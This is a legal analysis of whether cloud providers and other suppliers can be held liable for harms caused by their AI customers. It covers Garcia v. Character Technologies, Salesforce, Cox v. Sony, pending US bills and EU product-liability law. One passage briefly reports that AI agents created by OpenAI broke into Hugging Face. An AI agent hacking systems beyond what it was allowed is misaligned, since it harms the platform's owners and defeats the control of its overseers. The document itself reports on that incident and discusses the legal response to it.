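Ordinary business services do not count as substantial assistance. The leading authority is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2023. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the group, which used their platforms. The court ruled for the companies. Islamic State had uploaded its material as any user could, and the recommendation algorithms had matched it to interested users as they did with all other content.

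Judge Conway saw two differences. Anyone could open a Twitter account, but only "highly sophisticated parties" could get the services that Google sold to Character Technologies. Google had also tailored those services to its customer's needs, whereas Twitter had done nothing special for Islamic State. She also noted Garcia's allegations about how much Google helped, how long it did so and how close the two companies were, all of which courts weigh when deciding whether assistance was substantial.

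Two technology trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), filed a brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal. They argued that *Taamneh* requires a defendant to take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, and that selling a product which someone later misuses is not enough. They said the supposed tailoring was just Character Technologies choosing and configuring tools from Google's public catalogue, as every business customer does. They warned that if this were enough for liability, nearly every infrastructure company would be at risk, including Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud, the network company Cloudflare and the payment processor Stripe. Such companies cannot review what all their customers do, and the risk might make them more cautious about offering services at all.

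The associations had a good point about tailoring. Any developer that trains a large model on rented machines needs a big block of chips configured for the job, and the provider's engineers often help set it up. If tailoring is what distinguishes a cloud provider from Twitter, it will count against providers with almost all their important AI customers. Limiting the service to sophisticated buyers also seems a strange reason for liability, since a provider that rents to fewer people and knows them better is presumably safer.

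But the brief made the ruling sound broader than it was, because it barely covered the knowledge requirement. Stripe has no internal research into the dangers of its customers' products, and without actual knowledge the claim fails, however much Stripe helps them. If courts followed the order, a provider with large AI customers would be protected mainly by its lack of knowledge.

The complaint's dates also weakened the allegation that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. According to the complaint, Character Technologies made the cloud deal in May 2023, when Character.AI had been public for months and Sewell was already using it. Garcia would have needed evidence of what Google supplied before then, or of what the deal changed. The $2.7 billion licence came after Sewell's death, so it could be evidence of a close relationship but could not have contributed to the harm.

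### The settlement and its effect on Google

Google and Character Technologies asked to appeal immediately, but Judge Conway refused. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to decide it.

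In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, on terms they have not disclosed. No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the order, so other judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it. Other cloud providers do not know what Google paid, if anything, so they have little basis for estimating what a similar customer could cost them.

There is no public sign that the case led Google to change its cloud terms or check its cloud customers more closely. Google may have changed its privately negotiated contracts with large developers, but outsiders wouldn't necessarily know.

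The easiest ways for a provider to avoid another case like *Garcia* would not make any chatbot safer. It could offer every customer the same services, describe its engineering help as routine support, and discourage employees from writing down concerns about a customer's product. It could also avoid deals in which it both lends to a customer and licenses the customer's technology.

### Salesforce and Backpage

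In August 2023, the federal appeals court in Chicago applied a different knowledge rule and reached a different result in *G.G. v. Salesforce*. G.G. and her mother sued Salesforce, which had sold customer-management software to Backpage, a classified-advertising website that sex traffickers used heavily until US authorities seized it in 2018. A trafficker had advertised G.G. on the site when she was 13.

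The plaintiffs sued Salesforce under a federal statute that lets trafficking victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that it "knew or should have known" had broken the trafficking laws. The trial judge dismissed the case, but a divided appeals court revived it. The plaintiffs alleged that Salesforce had given Backpage repeated, tailored support that helped it grow when officials were already publicly linking the site to trafficking. As in *Garcia*, the court took the allegations as true. It held that Salesforce did not need to have known about G.G. herself. It also held that Section 230 did not protect Salesforce, because the claim did not treat the company as the publisher of the advertisements.

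Both suppliers had adapted a business service to one customer's needs. But Salesforce could be liable for what it should have noticed while serving Backpage, whereas Google's exposure depended on what it already knew from elsewhere. A "should have known" rule makes ignorance much less useful as a defence. Suppose that under such a rule a cloud provider has a 50% chance of liability if it does nothing, and a 20% chance if it has audited the customer and paid for better safety work. With the invented figures from the earlier example, doing nothing would cost the provider $9 million a year and enforcing would cost $5.8 million, so it would enforce.

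It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI. The trafficking statute is unusual, and no comparable federal law covers careless AI development. Backpage's reputation was also public, so it was fairly easy to argue that a supplier should have noticed. A developer that skimps on testing may look entirely respectable until something goes wrong, and a court would then have to decide what a host that cannot see the tests should have suspected. (The Supreme Court has since considered a supplier's responsibility for its customers' wrongs in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about internet providers and music piracy.)

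### Microsoft and the ChatGPT deaths

Claimants have also sued Microsoft over ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. In December, the executor of her estate sued Microsoft, OpenAI and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court, claiming that months of conversation with ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusion that people around him were plotting against him.

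The estate accuses Microsoft of more than hosting. It says Microsoft approved the 2024 release of GPT-4o, the version Soelberg used, knowing that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing. If the estate can prove this, it can argue that Microsoft shared in the decision that caused the harm, without having to argue that supplying computing power is wrongful in itself. A provider with no say over its customers' releases is not open to the same accusation.

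Soelberg's own estate filed a related suit in federal court that month. In March 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss or pause it because the state case raised much the same issues. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused. He doubted that the state case would settle the federal one, since whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm.

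The two cases can therefore proceed at the same time. Both estates bring claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, so a ruling on Microsoft may address product liability and negligence more than aiding and abetting. Judge Seeborg ruled only on the overlap between the two cases, and no reported decision yet addresses whether Microsoft can be liable.

### Proposals to widen liability

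The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would make some companies pay when an AI developer cannot. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A developer would be liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system for itself or for others, would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

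Under the exception, a court may hold the deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed if the developer is missing from the lawsuit because it is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer can then claim the money back from the developer, though that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. The exception directly addresses the judgment-proof problem. Because liability does not depend on what the deployer knew, a deployer would gain nothing by deliberately staying ignorant.

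The bill's liability provisions do not mention cloud providers. A provider that offers a finished model through its own interface could well count as operating it for others, but one that only rents out machines probably would not, because its customer runs the model.

The drafting also leaves a gap for developers that can pay something but not enough. The earlier developer, for example, has $100 million in assets and could owe $1 billion. If the victims sue it together with the company that deployed its model, the deployer has no right to be dismissed from the case, because the developer could not pay a likely judgment in full. But the rule that makes the deployer stand in for the developer applies only when the developer is not a party, so it is unclear who would owe the other $900 million.

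A newer Senate effort focuses on hacking by AI agents. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on the subject, two months after agents created by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for more public disclosure about incidents and how well safeguards work. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

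*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill by the following day. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its two main rules. People who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the existing federal hacking law. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

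"Reason to know" is close to the standard that exposed Salesforce to liability, but the bill applies it to the developer. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* likewise describes the senators' targets as the makers and users of advanced models. A company that only supplies the machines is probably neither. The bill could still affect it indirectly, because larger judgments would leave more developers unable to honour the indemnities they have given their cloud providers.

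### Proposals to limit liability

By contrast, the Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March, asks Congress to override many state AI laws. Among other things, it would bar states from holding AI developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. The framework is a set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress, according to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

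Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, argues that a developer's responsibility for its design is hard to separate from a third party's conduct, because a chatbot's output depends on both the design and the user. A state law requiring chatbots to have a crisis protocol would probably survive, but a developer could more easily attack a broader duty to monitor users and adapt the safeguards as liability for what users do. The law firm Alston & Bird also found it unclear how broadly the clause was meant to apply.

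The clause would matter most in a case like the hospital attack. If a criminal used a hosted model to break into the hospital's computers, the hospital might no longer have a state-law claim against the developer. It would then struggle to sue the cloud provider for aiding the developer, since aiding and abetting requires an underlying wrong. It could still argue that the provider aided the criminal, but that connection is far more remote. Most of the claims in *Garcia*, however, would probably survive, because the plaintiff blamed the design of the chatbot itself and the framework would leave states free to enforce their child-protection and consumer laws.

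Congress has since become less likely to override state law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that covers developers of the largest models, originally would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a rewrite in November that would let stronger state laws remain in force.

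Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). One House Democrat had already drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But Trump remains president and has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

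## Internet providers and music piracy

In *Garcia*, Google's potential liability depended partly on what it knew about its customer's product. For years, a comparable rule applied to U.S. internet access providers and music piracy. A provider that kept serving a subscriber it knew was pirating songs risked owing damages to the copyright owner. The lawsuit that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) produced an unusually detailed record of what one provider did with such knowledge.

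Cox connects about six million subscribers to the internet. It can match an internet address to an account, but one account may serve a household, a coffee shop or a college dormitory, and Cox can't tell which person there downloaded a song. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detected pirated music online, traced it to an internet address and sent a notice to that address's provider. Cox received 163,148 of these notices in about two years.

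The music companies paid MarkMonitor to search for infringement and had the results sent to Cox, so Cox could not stay ignorant of it by not looking. Cloud providers have no equivalent source of notices, because outsiders can't observe a training run on a private cluster the way they can observe public file-sharing.

### What Cox did with the notices

Cox said it responded to notices in steps. It warned the subscriber after the second notice about an account. After further notices, it cut off the connection until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned Cox and heard a warning. After 13 notices, the subscriber risked losing the account.

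Sony pointed out that in the two years Cox closed only 32 accounts for infringement, about one for every 5,100 notices, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Sony also cited statements by Cox employees who were fed up with the notices and preferred to protect subscriber revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

Both sides' numbers could be right. If most people stop after a warning, few accounts will reach 13 notices. Closing an account also punishes everyone else who uses the connection. But the 98% is Cox's own figure and covers only detected piracy, so a subscriber who switched to a method MarkMonitor couldn't see would presumably have counted as a success.

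In theory, the potential damages gave Cox a strong reason to close accounts. US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of the actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose a subscriber brings in $700 a year in profit (an invented figure) and shares ten more songs after Cox has received the notices. At the minimum award, closing the account makes financial sense if Cox thinks the chance of having to pay damages is above about 9%. At the maximum, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. Cox may have thought its warnings were sufficient, but it probably also thought a large judgment was very unlikely.

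### The $1 billion verdict

Sony and the others sued in 2018. Cox could not use the copyright safe harbour because an appeals court had ruled in an earlier case that it lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers at the time (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

The music companies relied on two forms of secondary liability. Contributory liability, as lower courts then understood it, covered a company that knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it, in this case by continuing to supply the connection. Vicarious liability does not require knowledge, but the company must profit directly from the infringement and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer.

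In 2019 the jury found Cox liable on both grounds and found the infringement wilful. It awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 per infringement (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). The minimum for the same works would have been about $7.5 million and the maximum about $1.5 billion. The finding of wilfulness allowed the jury to use the top of that range. Jurors do not explain their awards, but the 32 closures and the employees' remarks probably counted against Cox.

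In 2024 the appeals court upheld contributory liability but rejected vicarious liability, because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whether or not subscribers pirated music, and so did not profit directly from the piracy. The court also cancelled the $1 billion award before the case reached the Supreme Court, and ordered a new decision on damages. The award had come years after the conduct at issue, so the 32 closures show how a provider behaved when a huge judgment was only a possibility.

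### Mistaken removals

Companies that host or link to material are tempted to do the opposite and remove whatever a copyright owner complains about, so that they keep the safe harbour. A search engine loses almost nothing by deleting one link, unlike an access provider, which loses a paying subscriber when it closes an account.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, tested how reliable the complaints were. They drew a random sample of about 1,800 requests from more than 108 million that companies had received over six months and deposited in a public archive. Nearly all had gone to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would amount to about 4.5 million requests across the whole set. Close to 30% of the sample raised some question about validity, for example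 because the material might have been a lawful use.

The 4.2% figure is firmer, since a questionable request may still be correct. The study also counted faulty requests rather than wrongful removals, and Google rejects some requests. But in interviews for the study, some online services admitted to removing material when they were unsure, because they feared losing the safe harbour. Hamdani's model of the hosting company predicts this over-enforcement.

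These percentages can't be applied to AI. A complaint about a song names a work that someone can compare with the file, but a complaint that a developer's model is unsafe would be much harder to check. A cloud provider that had to act on such complaints would therefore probably make more mistakes, and each would harm the customer more than losing a link would.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways.

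One way is to show inducement, which means actively encouraging infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), two companies had marketed their file-sharing software as a tool for piracy. The other is to show that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. The Betamax video recorder did not fit that definition in 1984, because people could lawfully record a television programme to watch later, even though they could also copy it and sell the copies.

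Cox had not encouraged piracy, and it had sent warnings and suspended accounts to discourage it. Internet access also has many lawful uses. Thomas held that Cox could not be liable merely because it knew about the piracy and failed to do more to stop it.

Goldman (2026), in *Quick Comments on the SCOTUS Cox v. Sony Ruling*, welcomed the result but called the "tailored" standard new, because Thomas took it from a concurring opinion in *Grokster* rather than the Court's opinion. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accused the majority of misdescribing precedent and distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent".

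Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result for different reasons. She thought the court's precedents had left open other forms of liability, including aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that harm is certain or substantially certain to follow. Her example was a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone. She concluded that the evidence against Cox did not support inferring intent.

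Under Sotomayor's approach, a cloud provider would be in a worse position than Cox in one respect, because it knows exactly who its large customers are and often what they are building. But an audit of an AI model is unlikely to show that harm is substantially certain. In the earlier example, the provider still faced a 1% annual chance of a disaster after the audit. A provider could know that figure precisely and keep the customer without having the kind of knowledge Sotomayor described.

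### What the safe harbour is still worth

Sony argued that the safe harbour would have no purpose if providers were not liable for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that Congress had only created a defence. The statute does not make anyone liable, and it specifies that failing to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a provider that has another defence.

Thomas's reading of the text is fair, but he did not really answer Sotomayor's objection about incentives. A provider will meet the safe harbour's conditions only if it might otherwise lose a lawsuit. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection to a company that it knew ran a website consisting entirely of pirated material, or to a customer who explained that his last provider had cut him off for piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that under this rule the safe harbour would do nothing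 in future.

She may have slightly overstated the point. The Supreme Court did not review vicarious liability, so a service that takes a share of its users' infringing sales could still be liable. Cox's warnings also helped show that it had not encouraged piracy, which gives other providers a reason to keep some policy. But neither point gives an access provider that charges a flat fee much reason to close accounts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate whether providers stop complying, define contributory liability itself, or make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory.

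The invented figures from the cloud example show how a rule like this would work for AI safety. Suppose the provider's chance of liability after a disaster is 2%, whether or not it audited the developer. Doing nothing costs it $0.36 million a year, while auditing and enforcing cost $4.18 million, so it does nothing. Unlike a provider under the old knowledge rule, it has no reason to avoid finding out about the danger, because knowing would not increase its liability. For the same reason, it could ignore a damning safety report.

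### Technology suppliers after *Cox*

Lower courts disagree about how far the ruling goes. Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut* (2026) describes a suit by the streetwear brand Stussy against the online retailer Shein over copied designs. Shein argued that it merely ran a marketplace. On 6 November, Judge James Selna agreed that Shein could not be liable just for knowing about infringement and failing to stop it. But he let the claim proceed because Stussy also alleged that Shein had given suppliers data and instructions on what to make, and that some suppliers made nothing until they received them. Selna found that such active help might show an intention to assist infringement.

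Shein had said that it screened products and removed listings after complaints. Selna considered these efforts relevant but left the question of whether they were genuine to a later stage of the case. A company with a compliance programme might therefore win at trial but still have to pay for the litigation leading up to it.

A case against NVIDIA, which designs AI chips and supplies a software toolkit for building and training language models, is closer to cloud computing. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, the toolkit allegedly included scripts that located and downloaded The Pile, a collection of training data that contained the claimants' books. NVIDIA compared its toolkit to Cox's internet service, but the court refused to dismiss the contributory infringement claim and focused on the scripts rather than the toolkit as a whole. If other courts follow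 this approach, a supplier of a general-purpose platform could be liable for one component of it.

### Microsoft's supercomputers for OpenAI

News organisations and authors have sued Microsoft and OpenAI in New York over the use of their work to train language models. In April 2025 a judge explained why he had let the news organisations' contributory infringement claims against both companies continue (Schliep 2025, *Judge Details Preserving IP Claims Against Microsoft, OpenAI*). The later decision in *Cox* rejected the legal theory behind those claims.

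In August 2026, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft based on inducement and tailored services. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his finding that the newspapers had not shown good cause. They could have made these arguments from the start, and it was too late to reopen evidence gathering about Microsoft's intent and what it had built. Stein also dismissed their claims that Microsoft had contributed to infringement by end users. The two newspapers then dropped their contributory claims against Microsoft. Stein had not decided whether a supercomputer can be a tailored service.

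The authors kept their claim, which raises that question directly. They allege that Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and designed, built and maintained a "bespoke" supercomputing system for it, knowing or having reason to know of the copying. In a motion filed on 4 September, Microsoft (2026) replied that it had tailored the system to training language models, and that training is not the same as infringement. It cited the authors' own complaint, in which they had written that OpenAI could have trained on books in the public domain or paid for licences, and it would have used the same machines to do so.

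Microsoft probably has the stronger argument. Thomas's test depends on what a service is capable of, and a cluster of AI chips can train a model on licensed books as easily as on pirated ones. Customising the cluster for one developer changes how well it runs that developer's jobs, but doesn't remove its lawful uses. Sotomayor's example of the pirate website also supports Microsoft, because she assumed that a provider would not be liable even if its customer's whole business was unlawful.

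The plaintiffs' best reply is perhaps that Thomas wrote about "merely providing a service to the general public", and a custom supercomputer is not offered to the general public. But he stated the two-part test for service providers generally, so a court would have to narrow his rule for that distinction to matter. A claim about a smaller piece of work would stand a better chance. The NVIDIA case suggests that if a cloud provider's engineers wrote a tool that only fetched pirated books, the lawful uses of the surrounding machines might not protect the provider. There is no reported ruling yet on Microsoft's motion.

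The authors suing Microsoft also make claims that do not depend on tailoring. PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their brief of 24 October, in which they accuse Microsoft of infringing directly by passing copies of their books to OpenAI. They also argue that Microsoft is vicariously liable for OpenAI's copying. Cox escaped vicarious liability because it charged a flat fee, but cloud providers generally charge by use. A claimant would still have to show that the extra revenue came from the infringement.

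A claimant would also have to show that the provider had the right and ability to supervise the customer. This requirement could discourage safety oversight. If a cloud provider's contracts gave it audit rights and a veto over training runs, claimants could cite those powers as evidence that it could supervise the customer, even if it had wanted them for another purpose.

All the secondary claims fail if OpenAI's training was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Lawyers were finishing their written arguments on that question in late November, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026).

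### Why *Cox* does not settle injury claims

*Cox* is a copyright ruling and does not change state law on negligence, defective products, or aiding and abetting, which a hospital would mostly rely on if it sued a cloud provider after an AI-assisted attack. The aiding and abetting test in *Garcia* requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance, which is close to the combination that the Supreme Court has now rejected for copyright.

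The same facts can therefore matter in an injury case and not in a copyright case. In a separate brief in the authors' case, Microsoft (2026) wrote that OpenAI lacked the computing power to build ever more complex models, and that Microsoft supplied the money and infrastructure OpenAI needed. Under *Cox*, Microsoft risks little by saying this, because essential help is not enough for contributory liability. In an injury case, a claimant could quote the brief as evidence of substantial assistance. Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies, and Judge Conway counted this against Google, although nobody suggested that those services had no lawful use.

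Cloud providers will still cite *Cox* in injury cases. It follows *Taamneh* in 2023 and a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some illegal sales took place, but Mexico had not tied the companies to particular sales. All three cases arose under federal statutes, so they don't bind a state court deciding an ordinary negligence claim, though it may well be persuaded by the Supreme Court's caution about holding suppliers liable.

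## European product liability for component and service suppliers

American courts have mostly looked at what a supplier knew or intended before holding it liable for a customer's wrong, but neither matters under the European Union's new product liability law. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries that their defective products cause, and extends this liability to component makers, importers and some other suppliers. It expressly covers software, including AI. If a rented server counted as a defective component of the chatbot that runs on it, a cloud provider could not avoid liability by staying ignorant of what its customers build.

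### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new EU Product Liability Directive into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market on or after that date. The original wording excluded 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction included it. Older products stay under the 1985 law. However, a substantial modification turns an old product into a new one, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning.

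Many countries will be late in transposing the directive. By August, Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia in early November, but Lithuania's parliament had adopted its act on 25 June. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). On 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland.

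If a state misses the deadline for implementing the directive, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. But courts must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can, so for a while a cloud provider's exposure will depend on which country's law applies.

### Whether rented computing is a component

Under the Directive, a product is any movable item, and software counts whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Companies that develop AI systems are manufacturers. Information is not a product, so a publisher is not strictly liable for a wrong dose in an e-book. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the defect probably lies in the software that produced it, though the developer might argue that the advice is also just information. The recitals (explanatory passages before the binding articles) support treating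 the software as defective, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The law does not cover services as such, except for "related services". A related service is a digital service connected to a product so closely that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. It counts as a component, as does any other item, tangible or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it. A component's maker is liable only if the connection is within the product manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer made, authorised or consented to it.

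Rented computing seems to fit the definition, because a chatbot can't answer anything without servers and its developer chose them. The law firm Freshfields describes a digital service as the commercial provision and transmission of data through devices for electronic processing and storage, which describes a cloud fairly well.

A cloud provider could reply that the recitals give much narrower examples, such as traffic data for a navigation system or a service that regulates a smart fridge. They also exclude internet access, and the provider would argue that it is the same sort of general utility. But the recitals exclude internet access because the manufacturer does not control it, as when the owner of a smart fridge picks the internet provider. A chatbot's developer chooses the cloud provider itself. A court that read the definition literally would probably treat the rented computing as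 a component.

### Whether a sound server is a defective component

Suppose a chatbot tells a heart patient in Germany to take a dangerous dose of her medicine, and she ends up in intensive care. The developer trained its own model and runs it on rented machines, which did not malfunction.

The developer is liable if the chatbot lacked the safety the public has a right to expect. The cloud provider is liable as a component maker only if the computing was defective and made the chatbot defective. The claimant would probably struggle to prove either. People expect a server to run programs correctly and keep intruders out, and this one did. The model would have given the same advice on any other company's machines.

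In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a similar test for companies that modify someone else's model. If the original model also produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, its provider is responsible. Otherwise, the modification must be the cause. The same logic applied to hosting would almost always clear the cloud provider.

A claimant could still argue that a service built to run powerful AI models is unsafe if it has no way to stop a dangerous one, because courts must judge a product's safety in light of all the circumstances, including other products that people can be expected to use with it. Hacker and Holweg also argue that everyone in the AI supply chain must take whatever steps are possible and reasonable given their control over the system, but their argument is about negligence under national law. It explains why a host might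 have a duty to act, but doesn't make a working server defective.

Even if a court accepted the claimant's argument, the cloud provider could use the Directive's defence for component makers. It would escape liability if it proved that the chatbot's defect was attributable to the chatbot's design or to instructions from the chatbot's manufacturer. This defence closely fits a case where a dangerous model runs on sound machines. European law also lacks the alternative basis for liability that helped the claimant in *Garcia*, under which the maker of a sound component could be liable for substantially participating in its integration.

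The provider would have no such defence if faulty chips corrupted the model's calculations, or if a security hole let an intruder tamper with the model. It also could not reduce what it owed the victim by blaming the intruder. The law therefore gives a company that rents out machines a useful incentive to keep them reliable and secure, but no incentive to test the models that run on them. No court has yet ruled on these questions under the new law.

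### The chatbot on a managed platform

A managed platform adds the provider's own software, and each piece of it can be a defective component. For example, a training tool might silently discard the safety examples the developer supplied, or an update might disable a safeguard.

Content filters are the most exposed to liability. When a product's sole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. If the cloud provider sold the developer a filter for dangerous medical advice and the filter missed the overdose, the woman would have a much better claim against the provider. If the developer had switched the filter off, the design defence would probably apply again.

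The provider therefore has a reason to test its filters and to record how customers configure them. Supplying a filter also exposes the provider to a risk it would avoid by supplying none. Providers will probably keep selling filters because customers want them, but may become more cautious about what they promise.

Adapting a model carries a larger risk. Under the Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. It has the defences open to any manufacturer, and it also escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. On a managed platform, the customer usually adapts the model, so the customer takes on the role of manufacturer.

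Hacker and Holweg would use the same threshold for substantial modification here as under the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation. The EU's AI Office suggests that a modification is substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Hacker and Holweg would also count smaller changes that significantly raise the risk, such as training that removes a model's refusals. A cloud provider that made such changes for its own product would be responsible for the result.

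### The same model in the cloud's own catalogue

Suppose a German health-app company builds the chatbot on an American developer's model, bought through the cloud provider's catalogue. The app company is the chatbot's manufacturer, and the model is a component. Even though its servers are sound, the cloud provider can become strictly liable for defects in the model in two main ways.

A company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it is legally treated as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that they would owe compensation for injuries but not for financial losses. The name "Azure OpenAI" combines a Microsoft brand with OpenAI's name, so a court would have to decide whether buyers see Microsoft as the model's manufacturer.

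A cloud provider could also be liable as an importer. When the manufacturer of a product or component is outside the EU, the business that first places it on the EU market is liable too. If an American developer sells in Europe only through the cloud provider's catalogue, the provider looks very much like the importer. If the developer already sells the model directly to European customers, the provider may be only a distributor. The definitions suit physical goods better than software, and it's unclear whether "first" refers to the model as a whole or to each customer's access. AWS's contracts name the developer AI21 Labs as the seller of its models on Bedrock, which would help AWS argue that AI21 placed them on the market.

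A distributor's exposure is much smaller. It is liable only if it fails to identify its supplier or a liable business in the EU within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule covers some online platforms where consumers buy from traders, but it would usually not cover a catalogue for business customers. A distributor therefore needs good records of its suppliers. It may also insist that foreign developers appoint a representative in the EU, but it has little reason to test their models.

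Denmark could be an exception. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) describes a Danish draft under which distributors are liable unless they can show they were not at fault. A catalogue operator there would have some reason to examine what it sells. But the draft would also make distributors liable for negligence further up the supply chain, which their own checks might not reveal. Reed Smith expects disputes over whether EU law allows Denmark to keep this rule.

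### What the victim can prove and recover

Under the Directive, a claimant who shows her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This evidence includes documents the defendant has to compile from existing information. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

A court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The court also presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these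 presumptions.

The presumptions make it much easier to prove that a model was unsafe, which helps claimants against the developer and an importer. They help less against a company that rented out the machines, because the claimant would still have to show that a defect in the computing was likely.

In Germany, a company that is not being sued may still have to produce evidence, because the Bundestag extended disclosure to businesses outside the case, including suppliers and service providers, as A&O Shearman explains. These businesses can refuse to reveal their own trade secrets or those of others outside the case. That exemption does not cover a defendant's secrets, so if a cloud provider had audited the model of a developer being sued, a German court might order it to hand over the report. Developers may resist audits for that reason.

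Suppose the woman's losses are €2 million, the app company has €200,000 and the model's developer is bankrupt. If the cloud provider is liable as the importer, she can collect the full amount from it. The provider can then seek repayment from the other liable businesses, but will recover at most €200,000. No contract or national cap can reduce what it owes her. Indemnities between suppliers remain valid, but they are of little use if the customer can't pay. A manufacturer can also waive its right to recover from a small software supplier, so a large company may agree to bear a start-up's risk.

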